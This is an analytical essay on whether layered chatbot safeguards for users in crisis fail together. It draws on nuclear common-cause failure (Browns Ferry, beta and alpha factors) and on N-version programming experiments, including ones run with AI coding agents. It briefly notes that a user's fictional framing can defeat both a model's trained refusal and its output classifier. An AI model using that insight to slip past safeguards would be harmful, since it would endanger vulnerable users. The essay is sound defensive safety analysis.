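# Do Chatbot Safeguards Fail Together? Layered Protection, Common Causes and Users in Crisis

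## How chatbot safeguards are layered, and why independence matters

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce fitting replies. People use chatbots for homework, computer code and advice about their own lives, and some are suicidal or in another kind of crisis when they write. Chatbot companies try to prevent replies that could make things worse, such as instructions for self-harm, and to steer these users toward human help.

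Every company uses several safeguard layers, each meant to stop a harmful exchange if the others do not. Engineers call this defense in depth. A second layer helps only in conversations that the first layer got wrong, so its value depends on how well it performs in those conversations. It may perform much worse in them than it does on average.

### One message, layer by layer

Suppose a user talks to a chatbot for an hour about a breakup, then writes that they do not want to be alive anymore. Before the chat began, the model received a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company or app maker that users normally never see. These might include offering a crisis line whenever suicide comes up. Because someone wrote the prompt in advance, it contains nothing about this particular user. It has an effect only as far as the model follows it.

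When the model then composes a reply, it should apply its trained refusal, a learned habit of declining harmful requests and pointing to help. This habit is part of the model and involves no outside filter. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. The models refer users who express suicidal intent to the 988 hotline in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and a directory of helplines elsewhere. The model can read the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as fits in its working memory, but OpenAI conceded that parts of the safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. A further problem, which the company said it was still researching, arises when a user mentions suicide in one chat and then opens a new one.

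Classifiers are separate programs around the model that score messages, images or replies for risk and can trigger a block or an alert. An input classifier scores what the user wrote, and an output classifier scores the reply the model is about to give. OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers identify as violations of the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who have not logged in. According to OpenAI's October overview, *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. A detection can also lead to a milder response than a block. At the time, OpenAI automatically routed conversations with signs of acute distress to a model it considered better suited to them.

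Neither OpenAI document specifies how much text a classifier scores at once. This matters because a classifier that scores one message at a time can catch the sentence about not wanting to be alive, but it can't detect gradual escalation, in which danger builds over many messages and no single message looks alarming.

Monitoring and human review come next. A reviewer can read a whole conversation, or several by the same person, and can take steps that software usually may not, such as closing an account or calling the police. But reviewers are few. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped to produce, that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical in chat applications with millions of users, because decisions happen too fast. In practice, reviewers read what software has selected for them. The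 review channel that OpenAI described in August 2025 was for users who planned to harm *others*. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

Some safeguards act on the user's situation rather than the chatbot's reply. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. If session length alone triggers the reminder, it is crude but unusually independent, because it doesn't rely on interpreting the user's words and would still work if a despairing message were oddly phrased. Alerts go further by involving someone who knows the user. A parent can link to a teenager's account with the teenager's permission, and OpenAI may notify the parent when its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. These alerts therefore depend on detection, as do most of the steps that follow the model's answer.

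The layers also overlap in what they treat as dangerous. OpenAI describes its output classifier as detecting replies that go against the model's own safety training. If the company's policy counts some kind of reply as acceptable, the model isn't trained to avoid it and the classifier isn't designed to block it, so both can work perfectly and still let it through.

### Defense in depth, from bombs and reactors to chatbots

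The vocabulary of layered safeguards comes from industries where failures can kill people. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) took their definition of layered defense from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which asks for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense" so that safety doesn't depend on any single layer. They illustrate the stakes with a January 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms and the aircraft's breakup made two more useless, but the last, a low-voltage switch, prevented the detonation.

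Ee and colleagues conclude from this story that one layer, or even a handful, is too few for a technology like this. The story supports at least as well the reading that safeguards can fail together from a common cause. The loss of the aircraft caused all three mechanisms to fail, and a designer who had treated those failures as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of their happening together.

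AI companies have adopted both the idea of defense in depth and the term. OpenAI's post of August 2025 describes "a stack of layered safeguards" and attributes the automatic blocking of replies to its "defense in depth approach". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found the term in multiple Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, the documents in which AI developers set out how they will handle severe risks. Most of those frameworks deal with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, so they are evidence that the companies believe in layering, but much weaker evidence of how any company protects a user in crisis. Bengio and colleagues call defense in depth a core principle of risk management and compare it to masks, vaccines and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. They define it as layers of *independent* safeguards, but whether a given product's layers are independent remains to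 be shown.

The reason for having several safeguards is that some will not work as intended. It is therefore odd that OpenAI's post ends by saying that "safeguards are strongest when every element works as intended", though this is no doubt true.

### Reason's Swiss cheese

The best-known picture of defense in depth is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. It took more than a decade to reach its final form. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the first version to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, suggested the cheese some years later.

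The argument behind the Swiss cheese model is older than the image. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) looked at disasters such as Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl and concluded that a well-defended system almost never breaks from one cause. Several conditions, each necessary but none sufficient, have to combine to open a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defenses. Some are active failures, which are errors or violations with an immediate bad effect, usually by people on the front line. Others are latent failures, which are decisions by designers, managers or regulators that cause no visible damage until a local event triggers it. An analysis of 180 significant events in the nuclear industry from 1983 and 1984 had identified 387 root causes, and Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of them.

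In his 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason reduced the diagram to hazards, defenses and losses. He also changed "latent failures" to "latent conditions", on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. The best-known version appeared three years later in a medical journal. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) drew each defense as a slice of cheese and each weakness as a hole. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident can happen only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

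In a chatbot system, an active failure might be a reviewer closing a case too soon. A latent condition might be the threshold score at which a classifier triggers a safeguard. OpenAI reported that some content got past its blocks, usually because the classifier scored it as less severe than it was, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. People at the company had set those thresholds before the affected users began their conversations.

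Latent conditions also matter because one decision can put a hole in the same place in several slices. Engineers call the failure of several layers through one shared cause a common-cause failure. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) identifies an organization's culture as a shared cause that is uniquely suited to creating and sustaining "co-linear gaps" in the defenses because it reaches every part of the system.

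One criticism of the Swiss cheese model is that it gives investigators no method for deciding what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace, or how one hole relates to another. Larouzee and Le Coze cite a 2005 survey by Perneger of health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Only about half of them understood the arrow through the holes as a path toward an accident, and 30 percent identified an active error as a hole.

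Critics also object that the Swiss cheese model is static and linear. The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker argue that accidents in complex organizations arise from interactions between their parts, which a row of separate slices cannot show. Safeguard's *Pure reason*, a magazine article about Reason's work, similarly says that the model shows the final form of a failure but leaves out the slow erosion that produced it. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, goes further, treating the model as a row of dominoes under another name and adding that it assumes the barriers are independent.

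Larouzee and Le Coze answer that the critics target the simplified drawing of 2000 and overlook earlier versions. A 1993 version, for example, has a separate arrow for the direct effect of management decisions on the defenses. They also quote Reason's view that the model was never the kind of theory an experiment could refute. They argue that it is useful because it gives people with different training a shared picture to discuss, and it helped shift attention from the worker who made a mistake to the organization around them. They suggest that some of the hostility is commercial, since Reason and his critics have worked in the same market for safety advice.

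This is a fair defense against the charge that the model is static, and Reason's text, which describes moving holes, is better than his drawing. But it does not answer Leveson's point about independence. The 1993 arrow and the "co-linear gaps" of 1998 show that Reason had shared causes in mind, but the famous drawing, which is what people copy, cannot show that two holes move together. Bengio and colleagues use their own Swiss cheese diagram to explain how layers make up for each other's flaws.

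### The multiplication rule

How much independence is worth takes only a little arithmetic. Call a dangerous conversation that a safeguard treats as safe a miss, and call the share of dangerous conversations that every layer misses the joint failure rate. If the layers are independent, the joint failure rate is the product of the separate miss rates:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

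In a paper on AI safety techniques, Dung and Mai give the example of ten layers that each fail one time in ten. If the layers are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that whatever defeats one defeats all, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of the layers add no protection.

Real layers presumably fall somewhere between. For two layers, the general rule is

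$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ missed})$$

where the last term is the miss rate of layer B on just those conversations that got past layer A. Suppose both miss 10 percent overall. If B also misses 10 percent of what A let through, the pair misses 1 percent of dangerous conversations. If B misses half of what A let through, the pair misses 5 percent. A test of each layer on its own gives the same result in both cases, 10 percent and 10 percent, so separate tests cannot tell the two situations apart. When failures of two or more layers coincide more often than independence predicts, they are correlated failures. (The opposite can happen too. Layers that are good at different things may fail together *less* often than the product.)

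It does not take much correlation to ruin the ten-layer figure. Imagine, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of dangerous conversations are hard for every layer, perhaps because the user never states an intention outright, and that each layer misses nine in ten of these. On the other 95 percent each layer misses a little under 6 percent, which keeps its overall miss rate at one in ten. Assume also that within each group the layers fail independently. The joint failure rate is then almost entirely a matter of the hard group:

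$$0.05 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.017$$

Ten layers would miss about one dangerous conversation in 57, whereas simply multiplying their failure rates gives one in ten billion. Adding a similar eleventh layer would lower the miss rate by only a tenth. A layer that worked on the hard cases would lower it far more, even if its average score were mediocre. Reliability engineers measure this kind of dependence with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups.

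### What "failure" can mean

In the formulas, a layer either works or misses. Accounts of chatbot incidents use the word "failure" more broadly, and the kind of failure affects what a company should fix.

A miss occurs when a user is in danger but the safeguard scores the conversation as safe, as with the classifiers that OpenAI found to underestimate severity. Lowering the threshold for flagging a conversation reduces misses but causes more false alarms, in which the safeguard treats a safe conversation as dangerous. For example, someone who quotes a sad song might get a hotline number, or a parent might get a frightening message about a child who is safe.

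It can also happen that the detector works and nobody acts. What follows a detection, whether a block, a human review or a call to a relative, is the response step, and it can fail by itself: the queue is too long, say, or the company has no procedure for that kind of risk. So a layer that depends on a response protects the user only with probability

$$P(\text{detection}) \times P(\text{response} \mid \text{detection})$$

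If a detector catches 90 percent of dangerous conversations but only half of its alerts lead to a response, the system protects 45 percent of the users at risk. Even a perfect detector would raise that to only 50 percent.

Sometimes a protective layer is not on at all. Reason's main example is Chernobyl, where the test plan required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and where they later removed the reactor's remaining defenses. A chatbot layer can be missing for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's parental alerts work only if a parent has linked the accounts and the teenager has agreed to it. Without that link, the parent gets no message, however good the detector is. Bengio and colleagues point out more generally that the existence of effective safeguards does not ensure safety, because adoption varies across developers and settings. In the multiplication rule, a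 layer that is off has a failure rate of 1, so it does not lower the combined failure rate, even though it still appears on the company's list of protections.

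## The Browns Ferry fire of 1975: how engineers count shared causes

The standard example of a common-cause failure is a fire on March 22, 1975, at Browns Ferry, a nuclear power plant near Decatur, Alabama. The plant's backups were in working order, but their cables ran too close together. Zio (2025) uses this example in a lecture on reliability and distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which one component breaks and its load shifts to the others, making them more likely to break too. Either kind can make a set of backups fail.

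### How one fire reached both sets of safety equipment

American nuclear plants typically have two redundant trains of safety equipment, which the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International calls Division I and Division II. If one train fails, the other should still be able to keep the reactor safe, so losing both should take two separate failures. But at Browns Ferry, a single fire could reach cables from both divisions near the wall between the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room. The spreading room was directly below the control room for Units 1 and 2.

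Workers had opened the seal around the cables in that wall to add new cables. They were checking a temporary seal for leaks with a candle flame when the seal caught fire, according to *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to plants twelve days later. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on the cable-room side, and the draft carried the fire through the wall. The workers fought the fire where they could see it. By the time anyone realized it was also burning on the far side, it had seriously damaged the cables that controlled both units.

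NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the sequence for Unit 1. The fire started at about 12:20 p.m., and about 20 minutes later an operator noticed odd behavior in the controls and instruments, especially those for emergency cooling. The operator shut the reactor down at 12:51. Three minutes later the plant lost electrical boards that powered cooling systems, though the reactor still needed water because a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. At about 1:00 the main steam valves closed, which trapped steam in the reactor and cut off the steam supply to the pumps that had been feeding it water at high pressure.

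Taylor and McGrattan (2025), in *Response Bias of Electrical Cable Coatings at Fire Conditions*, report that the fire damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling equipment, and Unit 2 lost much of its own. Yet NRC's *Risk Methods Insights Gained From Fire Incidents* (2001), a review of 25 fires at nuclear plants, classes the fire as relatively modest by the usual standards of fire protection. It was also the only fire at an American plant, up to then, to have affected more than one safety train.

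The fire also made the control room's information unreliable. Operators received indications that three cooling systems had started, and short circuits between damaged wires most plausibly explain at least two such events. The same fire had therefore disabled safeguards and confused the operators who needed to know which safeguards they still had.

### What still worked

The fuel stayed covered largely because of equipment outside the emergency cooling systems. To help cool the core, the operators increased the flow from a pump that normally supplied water to the mechanism that moves the control rods, a step the plant's procedures didn't include. At about 1:20 they opened relief valves by remote control, which lowered the pressure in the reactor until ordinary condensate booster pumps could push water in. The water level fell from its normal 5.08 meters above the fuel, but never below 1.22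 meters.

Then, at about 6:00 p.m., the four relief valves in use closed again because the single solenoid valve that served them all failed. Pressure rose, the booster pumps could no longer supply water, and for nearly four hours only the control rod drive pumps were left. Normal shutdown cooling returned the next morning.

The NRC record lists several options that the operators still had but never used, including Unit 2's control rod drive pump and a cooling system they could have restored with a short piece of pipe stored nearby. With unusual valve settings, they could even have pumped in river water.

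The fire took about seven and a half hours to put out, partly because of the mistaken belief that water was too risky to use on electrical fires in nuclear plants. NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), a historical blog post, explains that fire specialists already favored water for electrical fires by the late 1960s. Nuclear regulators and the industry feared that it would short-circuit backup safety systems, so new plants commonly installed carbon dioxide systems instead. Workers at Browns Ferry discharged carbon dioxide into the cable room three times, but the reactor building kept burning. Firefighters got permission to use water at about 7:00 p.m. and put the fire out 45 minutes later. The belief about water was a shared cause on a larger scale, because it gave many plants the same weakness.

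### The separation rules that followed

Regulators had considered the independence of safety circuits before the fire. NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975* mentions a 1974 engineering standard on the subject and an NRC guide to complying with it, but Browns Ferry was older than both. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), by the special group that reviewed the fire, noted that regulators had issued the construction permit in 1966 based on what was known then, and that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it.

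The main new rule, Appendix R, took effect in February 1981. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* describes its purpose as ensuring that at least one cooling system would survive a fire in any area of the plant. Where redundant trains shared a fire area, the operator had to put a fire barrier between them or keep them 20 feet apart. The 20-foot option also required smoke detectors, automatic fire suppression, and nothing combustible in the gap.

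Operators did not always separate equipment, even at Browns Ferry. According to an NRC staff review written decades after the fire and quoted by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, the plant's owner relied on manual actions by workers in some areas instead. NIRS objected that the owner had skipped the formal exemption process, but the NRC staff judged the fire protection program adequate.

### The beta-factor model

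Before the fire, the NRC regulated mostly through fixed design rules. An NRC history lists the fire as one of three early events that sped up the move toward calculating risk, because it drew attention to fire as a "common mode" cause of multiple failures. Also in 1975, the engineer K. N. Fleming proposed a simple way to include such causes in the calculation.

Fleming's model takes the failure probability of one component, Q, and splits it. A share β (the beta factor) comes from causes that also disable the backup, and the remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect only that component. Two components can then fail together either through separate bad luck or through one shared cause:

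$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2 + \beta Q$$

Suppose that each of two layers fails one time in a hundred, so Q = 0.01, and that a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, so β = 0.1. If the layers failed independently, both would fail together at a rate of 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. In the beta-factor model, independent failures coincide at a rate of 0.009² = 0.000081 and shared causes add 0.001, for a total of 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. Shared causes therefore produce more than nine-tenths of the joint failures, though they cause only a tenth of each layer's failures.

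Adding layers shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone:

| Number of layers | Joint failure rate if independent | Joint failure rate with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

With these numbers, adding layers cannot bring the rate of joint failure below 1 in 1,000, because βQ is a floor. Halving β to 0.05 lowers the floor, and two layers then fail together about once in 1,700 times. Under this model, someone with a fixed budget who already has two layers gets more protection by making them less alike than by adding a third of the same kind.

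The second layer misses nearly 11 percent of the cases that the first layer missed (0.001081 divided by 0.01), compared with 1 percent of all cases.

### Where the value of β comes from

The 0.1 in the example is only a round number. For real equipment, engineers estimate β from records of past failures. Shared failures are rare, and one plant may have very few, so the NRC pools events from many plants in a database of common-cause failures. Analysts following its modeling guide, NUREG/CR-5485, begin by deciding which components belong in a group. As a later NRC report summarizes it, the members of a group are usually similar in features such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, and have a high potential to fail from the same cause. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) based the petroleum-industry beta factors and checklists in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented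 Systems* on operating experience.

When there are too few records to estimate β, engineers can use a scoring table. In the table in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, an assessor awards points to a design for precautions such as separation and diversity, then converts the total into a value of β. This method is convenient but somewhat circular, because the score reflects how many precautions the designers took, and it is evidence of independence only as far as earlier experience showed that those precautions work.

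Estimating β for a chatbot would require records of which layers missed which conversations, and companies seldom publish them. A scoring table would be easier to write, but nobody can yet say how many points a second classifier should get.

### What the beta factor leaves out

The main weakness of the beta-factor model is its assumption that a shared cause makes all components in the group fail at once. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, gives this as the basic assumption. It does no harm with two components, since a shared failure has to involve both, but it can mislead with three or more. A user's fictional framing might defeat a chatbot's trained refusal and its output classifier but have no effect on a reminder that appears after an hour of use, and the model cannot represent such a partial failure.

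The alpha-factor model replaces the single β with a set of ratios, one for each number of components that fail together. Imagine 100 recorded failure events in a system with three layers, of which 90 disabled one layer, 7 disabled two, and 3 disabled all three. The ratios are then 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The events caused 90 + 14 + 9 = 113 layer failures, and in 23 of these the cause also disabled at least one other layer. An analyst using the beta-factor model would set β at 23/113, about 0.2, and with Q = 0.01 would predict that all three layers fail together about 1 time in 490. But only 9 of the 113 failures came from events that disabled all three layers. With the alpha-factor model, which counts those events separately, the analyst would predict about 1 in 1,200.

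O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, call the alpha factor model one of the most widely adopted models of common-cause failure. A further limitation is that its ratios average over every cause in the records, so a fire and a badly written maintenance manual count alike. Their extension addresses this. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a version that explicitly includes the causes of failure in the calculation.

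Two further cautions apply to chatbots. Engineers developed these models for groups of similar components, such as three identical pumps, whereas a trained refusal and a message to a parent have little in common and surely have different failure rates. A pump also faces much the same task every time it starts, while some conversations are far harder to judge than others. The arithmetic is still a good reason not to multiply miss rates, but it would be a mistake to use a value of β from pumps for classifiers.

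### The engineers' remedies, and whether a chatbot has them

The features that engineers use to group components also suggest how to make those components less likely to fail together. Engineers separate them physically, assign different staff to them, stagger the tests, and use different designs. The nuclear guides do not cover chatbots, so any match between these remedies and a chatbot's safeguards is an analogy, with no measured β to support it.

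A layer that draws on different information, such as how long the session has lasted or what a relative has noticed at home, is a closer counterpart to physical separation than a classifier that runs on different servers from the model. Separate servers help in a power cut, but not with a misleading conversation, because both programs read the same words.

The emergency response can also undo the benefit of keeping equipment separate. In a 1989 fire at the Oconee plant, described in the NRC review of 25 fires, one set of electrical switchgear burned, and the staff cut power to the undamaged second set so that they could use water on the first. The plant lost the use of both sets, though neither was safety equipment. A chatbot company that closes an account after one alert may do something similar, because it loses every later chance to notice that the same user is in danger.

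Different staff could mean that one crew maintains Division I and another maintains Division II, so that a single misunderstanding doesn't affect both. A chatbot company could likewise have separate teams train the model, build the classifier and write the tests. This would help with slips and blind spots, but much less with a gap in the company policy that all the teams follow. Human reviewers are partly comparable to the operators at Browns Ferry, who had their own view of the instruments and noticed the trouble within about 20 minutes. But a reviewer who reads only what a classifier has selected can't see what the classifier missed.

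Staggered tests are the least obvious remedy. Suppose a technician tests each of two pumps every four weeks. If the technician tests both on the same day, a shared fault that appears at a random moment goes unnoticed for two weeks on average. If the technician alternates between the pumps, testing one every two weeks, the average falls to one week, provided that finding one dead pump prompts a check of the other. Staggering also makes the technician less likely to make the same mistake on both pumps.

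For a chatbot, staggering works better with updates than with tests. A pump wears out between inspections, but a flaw in a classifier's training data is there from the first day, and running the same test questions again will not reveal it. A company could avoid replacing its model and its classifier in the same week, so that a bad update to one runs alongside an older version of the other. The NRC drew a related lesson from the Browns Ferry fire, which arose from changes to a plant in operation. In its April 1975 bulletin, it told operators to review their policy on putting off such work until a shutdown, though a chatbot with millions of users has no scheduled shutdown.

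Chatbot companies could adopt one of the NRC's practices with little effort. When inspectors find a deficiency in one component, the NRC adjusts its estimate of common-cause failure to allow for the chance that all of the component's backups have the same deficiency. Similarly, when a company finds that its classifier missed a conversation, it could check whether the model, the reviewers and the alerts would have missed it too.

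Using different designs seems the most natural remedy for software. A company can buy a classifier from another developer, build one on a different model, or add a crude word list. The pump that helped Unit 1 through the afternoon was different in this sense, because it was designed for another job. But two classifiers have the same job and often the same written specification, and a second one lowers β only if its builders make different mistakes from the builders of the first.

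## The Knight and Leveson experiment: why separately built programs fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority's answer. Engineers who developed the method hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. If each of three versions fails one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a million.

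By the mid-1980s the method was in use where failures could kill people. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg, where any disagreement turned the lights red. Some advocates also hoped to save money on testing by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and accepting whatever they agreed on. All of this depended on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. According to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, no earlier experiment had properly tested that assumption.

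### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

For their 1986 paper, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, had 27 students each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Nine of the students were in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine. Each program had to read radar points, check fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

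The students knew why independence mattered and had instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each received fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same tests for every program might have filtered out the faults they shared.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. They counted a difference in any of the 241 outputs as a failure. They estimated that a million unusual radar events correspond to about twenty years of operation.

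Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and even the worst failed on only 9,656 inputs, less than 1 percent of the total. The average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Some coincidences would happen by luck, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. If the programs fail independently at rates $p_1, \dots, p_{27}$, the chance that more than one fails on a given input is

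$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

where $P_0$ is the chance that none fails and $P_1$ the chance that exactly one does. With the published failure rates, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million. The observed number was ten times as large and lay about 100 standard deviations above the expected one (z = 100.51). A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

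Version 25, from Irvine, failed on 97 inputs. Version 3, from Virginia, failed on 94 of those 97, although it failed on only 0.23 percent of inputs overall. From that rate alone, you would have expected it to get all 97 right. Version 24, by contrast, failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any of the Virginia programs.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average failure rate from 700 in a million for a single program to about 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million.

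### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One fault involved the case where three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can detect this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two values. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another program failed.

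The same mistake doesn't always cause failures on the same inputs, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but at limited precision it sometimes does. The fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

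Programs can also fail on the same inputs because of faults that look unrelated, in different parts of the code. This puzzled Knight and Leveson until they realized that certain inputs led both programs through computations that happened to go wrong. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines these cases. To find out whether its two classifiers fail independently, a chatbot company therefore has to check which conversations each one misses, because classifiers with different bugs can still miss the same ones.

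Knight and Leveson suspected that the students made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch individual slips but leave common misconceptions behind. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. Even the student with the most experience of real-time systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that others also had.

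### The advocates' objections

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the experiment, arguing that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one, somewhat angrily, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

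The critics said their own experiment had come out differently. In six programs built at UCLA, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that failures are what matter, because a voter compares outputs, and that nobody had tested whether the UCLA programs failed independently.

The failure rates make it hard to believe another complaint, that classroom programmers with a casual process had produced poor programs. The Virginia and Irvine programs failed on average 0.07 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent in an earlier UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson allowed that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. They also agreed that 200 acceptance tests would be far too few for life-critical software. But in a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely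 to reveal the faults that caused correlated failures.

The critics questioned the scale of the problem, contrasting the experiment's six-page specification with their own 64-page one. Knight and Leveson answered that both programs were tiny by industrial standards, and that the longer specification left programmers less room to differ because it prescribed algorithms and data structures.

The reply is convincing on independence but less convincing on how far the result extends, though the 1986 paper had limited its conclusion to the one application. The critics may well have been right that a stricter process produces fewer shared faults, but they had no measurements to show it. A NASA-led repetition with twenty programs from four universities reached the same conclusion as the 1986 paper, and is better evidence than either side's arguments. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy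 as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), the journal report on that repetition, was co-written by Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly.

Independence might still hold for extremely reliable programs, such as those for aircraft, where regulators want less than one failure in a billion hours. But Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming it at such low failure rates.

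### The same experiment with AI programmers

For decades, the main practical obstacle to N-version programming was cost, since writing N versions cost about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) attributes a recent revival of interest to language models, which have made extra versions cheap to produce.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI models in place of the students. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies and asked each for three programs, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen, and 27 of those never failed on the next million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently (z =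 29.2).

Much of this seems to come from one mistake. Some of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the AI programs computed the circle that passes *through* all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much bigger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake turned up in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' tools. The Rust programs alone had 419 joint failures, when about 5 would be expected if they failed independently.

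Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider their results the strongest evidence yet that the method is useful. When they formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 per million to 131. That is a real gain, but over half of the failures came from a single faulty program, which any two correct programs can outvote. Voting doesn't help when two of the three programs have the circle mistake, so the failure count at the 95th percentile barely moved, from 429 to 419. The specification has also been public for forty years, so it, or other people's solutions to it, may have been in the models' training data.

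Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems rather than one specification. They had twelve models, mostly small or slightly old, write solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt. Majority votes among five programs achieved only 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Asking for a step-by-step or an unconventional solution made almost no difference. This may not hold for conversations, but if it does, a company gains little from a second classifier that runs the same model as the first with a new prompt.

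The manual inspection by Nogueira and colleagues shows that programs can share a flaw even when test results make them seem diverse. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them used only totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

### Why independent work does not give independent failures

Knight and Leveson assumed in their calculation that a program is equally likely to fail on any input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out what happens without that assumption. Their result holds even if the programmers never talk to each other, copy each other's work or share a textbook.

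For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a program chosen at random from all those that might have been written fails on $x$. This chance is high for hard inputs and near zero for easy ones. Its average over all inputs is $p$, the failure rate of a typical program.

Now choose two programs at random. Their authors worked separately, so on one particular input the chance that both fail is simply $\theta(x)^2$. To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over the inputs:

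$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The $p^2$ term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance of θ, which measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, is added to it. This variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

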